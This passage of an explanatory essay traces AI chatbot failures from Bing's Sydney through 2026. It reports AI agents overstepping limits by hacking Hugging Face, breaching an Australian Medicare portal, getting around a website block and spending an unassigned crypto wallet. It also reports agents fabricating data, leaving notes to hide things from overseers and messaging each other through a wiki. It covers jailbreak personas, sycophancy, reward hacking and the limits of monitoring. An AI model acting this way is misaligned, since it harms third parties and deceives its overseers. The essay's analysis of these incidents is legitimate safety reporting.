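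He also wrote that RLHF had reduced how often ChatGPT gave racist remarks, dangerous advice and similar answers, "although not to zero". This limit is the main lesson of the jailbreaks, though he did not cite them as evidence for it.

Russell did not mention Sydney in his spoken statement. In the transcript of the July hearing, another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he says that language models "probably absorb all-too-human goals". His example of a badly chosen objective, though, is social media software that maximises clicks. He wanted the government to force companies to recall systems that broke certain rules, including a rule against defaming real people. Bing Chat would arguably have broken that rule when it accused the reporter Matt O'Brien of murder.

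### What Congress and the White House did

In May, Blumenthal called the loss of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare". By July he had become more concerned about control. He opened his remarks by saying that people were gripped by "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control", and he spoke of human extinction.

Sydney probably did not cause this change, because the episode was already three months old at the first hearing. The researchers' and executives' statement on extinction came out between the two hearings. Blumenthal mentioned the fear he had caused in May by playing a clone of his own voice, and he said the witnesses' written evidence had reinforced people's nightmares. Russell's evidence included Sydney, so the episode may have contributed indirectly, but Blumenthal did not single it out.

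Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to keep AI companies from using Section 230, a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal said the bill was based on what witnesses had told them. In May, several senators had described Section 230 as part of Congress's failure to regulate social media, the comparison they made most often.

Blumenthal also welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had just made at the White House, but complained that they were "unspecific and unenforceable". He did not link the bill or the commitments to Sydney or DAN. Marcus's change of career was the clearest decision that any witness traced to Sydney.

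### The hope for a warning shot

Some people who worried about AI had hoped that Sydney would be a warning shot, a failure that does little harm but persuades people of a larger danger. *Bing's threats are a warning shot* makes this argument at length under the heading "Not just a bug". It treats Microsoft's explanation that long chats confused the model as an evasion, because a leading technology company had built a powerful system and "had no idea how it would respond".

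The essay argues that it does not matter whether Bing Chat meant its threats, because its makers did not know how to control it and later models will be more powerful. It calls current models the weakest and most manageable there will ever be, and urges business leaders to question a race that rewards companies for releasing products as fast as possible.

The essay mentions the suspicion that Bing Chat had received only supervised fine-tuning, but does not address how this affects its argument. If the suspicion was correct, Sydney was a better warning about hurried companies than about the best training available. One reader of Evan Hubinger's collection of Bing Chat's replies took this narrower view, calling the episode a potential warning shot about a company's "internal practices". Another wrote that safety advocates "must not squander this moment" and should use it to push for slower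 and more careful research at AI companies.

Their hope had some basis. Mowshowitz wrote that week that a "bunch of people who had not previously freaked out" were now doing so, and that the investor Paul Graham found Bing Chat's replies alarming.

### Branwen's objection

Gwern Branwen, who had argued that Microsoft skipped RLHF, later concluded from the response to Sydney that there would be no warning shots. A warning shot, he wrote, is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so they have to infer the danger. Anyone who does not already believe in the danger can dismiss the same event as an "easily patched minor bug". Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore promising only to take it seriously once something convinces them.

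Others in the discussion proposed historical warning shots, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Branwen replied that nobody had died there and that at least eight other nuclear accidents had been more serious. He thought people identify warning shots only in retrospect, by the size of the reaction, which has little to do with how bad the event was.

Part of this follows from ordinary probability. A person who updates consistently on new evidence will have

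$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{event} \mid \text{danger is real})}{P(\text{event} \mid \text{danger is not real})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that two people agree an event like Sydney is three times as likely if AI is dangerously hard to control as it is otherwise. If the first thought the danger 50 percent likely beforehand, they should now think it 75 percent likely. If the second thought it 1 percent likely, they should now think it about 3 percent likely. Both treat the event as equally strong evidence, but only the first has much reason to demand that companies stop. A third person, who thinks haste fully explains Sydney's threats, would consider the event about equally likely either way and barely change their mind.

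The same arithmetic shows why Branwen's conclusion is too strong. Four such events would take the sceptic from 1 percent to about 45 percent, if each was independent evidence and they did not all come from one careless company. People can also avoid the circularity by stating in advance which failure would change their minds and what they would do then.

Branwen mocked the computer scientist Andrew Ng for trusting that the warning would be obvious. Ng had described how his children, aged five and three, tried to deceive him at hide-and-seek and gave themselves away by giggling. He expected that if AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, "we will see it coming from far away". But seeing an early, clumsy version of a problem is useful only if people treat it as an early version, and many people laughed at Sydney because it was clumsy.

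Marcus is a partial counterexample to Branwen. Sydney surprised him and he changed his work because of it, but he had distrusted language models for years, so his views did not have to change much. A reader of Hubinger's collection had assumed that a company as cautious as Microsoft would not release such a chatbot until it stopped making up facts. The reader learned something about corporate caution from the event, but did not know what to conclude except to be "generically more pessimistic".

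Microsoft's response fits Branwen's objection fairly well. The company restricted the chatbot, then began loosening the limits within days. Branwen had already compared the ChatGPT jailbreaks to an old problem in computer security. "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a well-known 1996 article, explained how attackers could take over a program by overfilling the memory it had set aside for data. Experts had known of such weaknesses since the 1960s. Many programmers fixed individual flaws but kept using the languages that made them possible, and attackers were still finding new flaws in 2023. Branwen feared that AI companies would patch jailbreaks in the same way and keep the underlying method.

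A company would want to stop the threats whether or not it had learned the larger lesson, so quick patches don't prove that it missed that lesson. A change in how companies trained or released their next models would be better evidence that they had taken Sydney as a warning. OpenAI's care with GPT-4 was not such a change, because its months of work on the model began well before Bing Chat launched.

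### "Free Sydney"

Other people liked Sydney. The technology writer Ben Thompson called talking to it "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Thompson compared the experience to Hades, a video game in which the player starts again after every death but the story continues. Users had to learn how to get past the ordinary search assistant and "unlock" Sydney, and a question that triggered a web search could send them back to the beginning. One reader of Hubinger's collection, which was meant to show how badly the chatbot was misaligned, joined the waiting list because the chatbot sounded fun.

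Affection for Sydney lasted, and in August 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY" on social media. He may well have been joking, but some people's sympathy was serious. Another reader of the collection argued that chatbots imitate people and so have personalities and emotions, and that making them deny this was unhealthy. This reader wanted developers to give chatbots the character of good, emotionally stable people.

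Branwen's objection is about what observers already believe, but this reaction also depended on what they wanted. Sydney's admirers could prefer the stranger system underneath even if they agreed with safety researchers that the polite assistant was a thin layer over it.

People who complained that Microsoft had locked Sydney up, or lobotomised it, assumed that the company could do so whenever it chose. They could therefore be fascinated by the failure and still believe, wrongly, that the chatbot was under control.

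### Whether the preview worked as intended

In the discussion of Hubinger's collection, a reader made a respectable argument that Sydney was not a warning because the process had worked. The reader pointed out that a company runs a closed test because it expects faults and wants a limited group of people to find them. On this view, the preview succeeded because testers exposed Bing Chat's faults and Microsoft imposed limits ten days after the launch.

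Altman defended this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in general terms before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The company releases systems while they are "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", so that people and governments have time to learn their limits. He thought it would go badly if a company built a very powerful system in secret and then released it all at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the July hearing that it was not easy to detect all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely.

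Even Marcus accepted part of this, telling the senators that companies could release a system to a million or ten million people and discover its risks before they reached 100 million. Bing Chat had about a million testers when it became notorious, so the preview was within the limits he proposed. He objected instead to Microsoft's decision to keep the chatbot online once the problems were obvious.

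This is a good defence of holding a preview, but a weaker defence of Microsoft's oversight. Users and reporters discovered the faults, and Microsoft alone decided how serious they were and when to give more people access. Marcus wanted outside reviewers to examine a system before its wide release, and an agency to have the power to recall it afterwards. Microsoft also missed complaints during the Indian trial, which weakens the claim that the process worked.

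Amodei added that releasing a system widely to find its faults "is what creates the risk". The risk was tolerable with Bing Chat, which misbehaved openly within days and could do little except talk. A preview would protect much less against a system that could do serious damage the first time it failed, or one whose faults appeared only after the company released it to everyone.

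## Later chatbot failures, 2024 to 2026

If Sydney and DAN had taught people that a polite chatbot may still be poorly controlled, later failures should have been easier to understand. Three made the news between February 2024 and July 2025, and each developer blamed a different cause. By 2026 AI systems were also carrying out tasks on computers, and the most serious failures were actions they took while nobody was watching.

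### Copilot's threats

In late February 2024 people began posting hostile replies from Copilot, Microsoft's new name for Bing Chat. Many came from a prompt, copied from user to user, that treated the chatbot as an all-powerful being named SupremacyAGI. Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI* quotes replies in which Copilot demanded worship and threatened a user with an "army of drones, robots, and cyborgs". That user needed a few tries to get Copilot to adopt the persona.

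Microsoft said that users had deliberately tricked Copilot and that the resulting behavior was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended" (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*). The company strengthened its filters to catch such prompts.

This is a fair description of SupremacyAGI, a jailbreak much like DAN, but it fits two other exchanges less well. Someone who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to leave out emojis, saying they caused extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologised, used three more and wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should end his life. It told him he had a lot to live for, then said that maybe he didn't. Fraser said there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about how he got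 this response.

The emoji request may well have been a trap, but a person in distress could have typed either message in good faith. The emoji exchange also looks like the drift that Mikhail Parakhin had described in Bing Chat's long conversations. Once Copilot had broken its promise, it was continuing a text about an assistant that hurts someone who has asked it not to, and cruelty was a likely next step.

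People did remember Sydney this time. Davalos and Bass noted the "echoes" of the year before, and one user announced that "Sydney is back". Windows Central presented the replies as a glimpse of AI "spiraling out of control". But Microsoft kept treating hostile users as the problem. In March Sarah Bird, who had described Bing Chat's training in 2023, explained new defences that block suspicious inputs in real time. Fortune (2024) lists repeated questions and prompts that describe role-playing as the signs of an attack. A filter for those signs would help against SupremacyAGI but probably not against a plain question like Fraser's.

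### ChatGPT's flattery

ChatGPT failed in the opposite way in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it praise users excessively and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Within days it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

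A simplified version of the reward shows how that can happen:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{clicks}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on users' clicks. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and the click signal scores it two points above. The flattering answer gets the higher total when $2w > 1-w$, or $w > 1/3$. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore switch training from favouring candour to favouring flattery. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company can reverse what its training rewards without meaning to.

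The update had mostly done well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its launch checks included no test for flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts were mostly used to track progress. Two years after Sydney, OpenAI's launch checks were still better suited to catching jailbreaks like DAN than problems with a model's own behaviour like Sydney's. The company promised that such behaviour problems would block launches in future.

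Neither of OpenAI's explanations mentions Sydney. In a post included in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, a user compared the update to the trouble Google's Gemini had with historically inaccurate images and called GPT-4o the "most misaligned model released to date by anyone". The word "misaligned" had been rare in press coverage of Bing Chat.

Flattery is harder to recognise as a failure than Sydney's threats, which anyone could see were wrong. It looks like politeness, and many of the people it affects will be pleased with it. Users' approval helped cause the problem and was also part of OpenAI's reason for thinking the update was ready. Microsoft had also cited users' favourable ratings in its first post about Bing Chat's problems.

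Flattery may also do more harm than threats. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post from 2026, puts GPT-4o first in a list of three "warning shots" from OpenAI. It claims that the model encouraged delusions and suicides even after the rollback. The post gives no figures, but people were certainly bringing serious problems to ChatGPT. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time and admitted that it had not focused on how many of them wanted deeply personal advice.

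### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that the company was removing "inappropriate" posts the next day.

xAI apologised and blamed a software update that it said was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had brought back outdated instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts, and it was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that xAI removed the old code and published its new system prompt.

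Musk gave other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning from the model underlying Grok.

These explanations are compatible if the instructions triggered something the model had already learned, as the DAN prompt had done with ChatGPT. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, similarly judged that Grok's training and its new instructions had both probably played a part. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. xAI's statement is therefore a believable account of what triggered the posts, but not of why Grok could write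 them.

Czopek compared the posts with other incidents involving Grok. The obvious older precedent was Tay. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, but xAI released its next model, Grok 4, within days of the posts.

Gary Marcus originally complained that ChatGPT had made people think toxic output was coming under control. Grok's toxic posts are the clearest later evidence against that belief, though only for one company. xAI had deliberately loosened Grok's rules, so the posts do not show that a developer trying hard to prevent such output would have failed.

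### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the forum post, the models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports another case, in which outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been using it as a message board, and the company acknowledged that it had not told the public.

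OpenAI then published a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six cases. One model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up. Another left notes for its later runs, with advice such as "Be transparent only if asked."

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one that OpenAI classed as critical, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent got round the block and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical had come up several times in its written reasoning.

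A model being tested on 26 June found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the money to complete its task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI learned of this in September.

Training may have encouraged such behaviour much as it encouraged flattery. In the hospital-data case, another AI model graded the answers and marked some of them correct even though the agent had broken in to get the data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that OpenAI's earlier training had probably rewarded cheating: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway."

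The count of 19 does not measure how common these failures are, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and a single case can include many occurrences. In one case, a model wrote notes rejecting its normal constraints 27 times. OpenAI found some of the failures in a review of billions of runs, which suggests they were rare.

### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case is the breach of a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

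OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and read public and non-public files. It also created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

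The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the breach is not evidence that an ordinary ChatGPT user could have caused one by accident. But OpenAI had let it operate on the live internet, where the missing safeguards affected people who had never agreed to take part in a test.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's response.

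Users noticed Copilot's threats immediately and ChatGPT's flattery within a weekend. The Medicare agent had no user who could take a screenshot, so the public depended on OpenAI to search its own records and report what it found.

### Polite speech and authorised action

A system can be courteous and still exceed its instructions. An agent might politely report, "Here are the spending figures you asked for," whether it took them from a public table or broke into a server to get them. To judge whether the agent behaved well, a reader has to know what it did and what it had permission to do.

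The same is true of the people who rate answers in RLHF. They can easily see that an answer is rude, but they can't see that it is dishonest about the system's methods unless they also see a record of how the system got the answer. This training is therefore likely to make a system polite well before it makes the system trustworthy.

Rudeness was a poor measure of how well a chatbot was controlled. Sydney was alarming to talk to, but it could only search the web and write text. The agents of 2026 could break into a portal or spend someone else's money without insulting anyone. People who had learned from Sydney to watch for hostility would have been right to distrust Microsoft's product, but they might have trusted a pleasant one too much.

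The agents' written reasoning was a better warning sign than their manners. In both the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, a person or program reading the reasoning as it appeared would have had good grounds to stop the agent. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, and blocked models from accessing the live internet during those runs. But this kind of monitoring has limits, because some agents have weakened the systems meant to catch them.

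OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows a developer paying attention to more than tone. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says the release had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that it was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to describe its actions accurately.

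This was the sort of decision OpenAI had promised after the flattery incident, and a clear change from Microsoft's release of Bing Chat despite OpenAI's reported warning. But it is a less complete safeguard than it would have been in 2023, because a company can no longer assume that a model is harmless until customers have it. The Medicare agent caused trouble without ever being released. Jain seemed to accept this and, Ray reports, wanted models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

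### Sydney in later models' training data

Gwern Branwen predicted in 2023 that the Sydney character would outlast Bing Chat. Transcripts, screenshots and articles about Sydney were accumulating online, and Branwen expected that any later model trained on them would contain the character and that a prompt could bring it out.

In August 2024 a Twitter user known as xlr8harder got the base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model at the time, to write a rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's voice. The rant prompted Roose's column about chatbots' hostility toward him.

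This confirms that later models knew about Sydney, but it does not show that they had become more like it. A base model will imitate almost any well-known character when prompted, and Llama could presumably have written in Roose's voice as well. Hostility towards Roose is slightly stronger evidence, because it suggests that the models had learned from the articles to associate his name with that attitude, but it does not establish a general tendency to threaten people.

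Branwen thought the same text might have caused later Sydney-like behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and in Copilot. Copilot is weak evidence for this because it directly succeeded Bing Chat and could have inherited the behaviour without being trained on text about it.

Experiments offer a better test because researchers can control what a model reads. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by cheating, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done. The researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. Documents saying that Claude models reward hack made the models more likely to do it, though ordinary assistant training removed the most severe effects.

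Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in tests, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers deliberately increased the amount of such text, so the results cannot show how much a few thousand articles about Sydney matter in a much larger collection of training text.

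In one of OpenAI's cases from 2026, a model in training wrote a note telling itself that it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots" and did not answer to corporations. People have been posting jailbreak prompts with very similar wording since DAN, and the model could have picked it up from them. It could also have arrived at the wording in another way, and OpenAI's description does not establish where it came from.

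Even if descriptions of bad AI behaviour make it slightly more likely, that is not reason enough to stop reporting it. The Medicare case shows the harm secrecy can do, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that developers can counteract the effect by adding examples of better behaviour.

### Calls for slower development and outside testing

The 2026 incidents played a much more direct part in policy arguments than Sydney had. When OpenAI published its first six cases in September, it also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). In 2023, Sam Altman had told senators that OpenAI wanted safety standards rather than a pause.

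Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in "An Alien Mind", an essay on the company's alignment blog. The title resembles Connor Leahy's earlier description of Sydney.

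These calls probably had other causes besides the incidents. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's announcement that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". He thought the company was reacting partly to what had happened and partly to how capable its next models were becoming. A leading company may also have commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down together.

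In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside testing of the most advanced models and place evaluators inside AI companies. The incidents support both ideas. Outsiders discovered the German wiki because the agents had left thousands of public posts there, but they would have had little chance of connecting the Medicare breach to OpenAI, which found it in its own records. Evaluators who could only test a finished model would probably have missed the breach too.

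In Australia, the breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies. Information Age reports that it also strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government plans to introduce in 2027. No government had reacted this way to Sydney, perhaps because Sydney had only threatened individuals, whereas this agent had entered a government's computers. Albanese's best-known complaint was that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A law that made companies report such breaches sooner would address that complaint, but it would not by itself make an agent follow its instructions.
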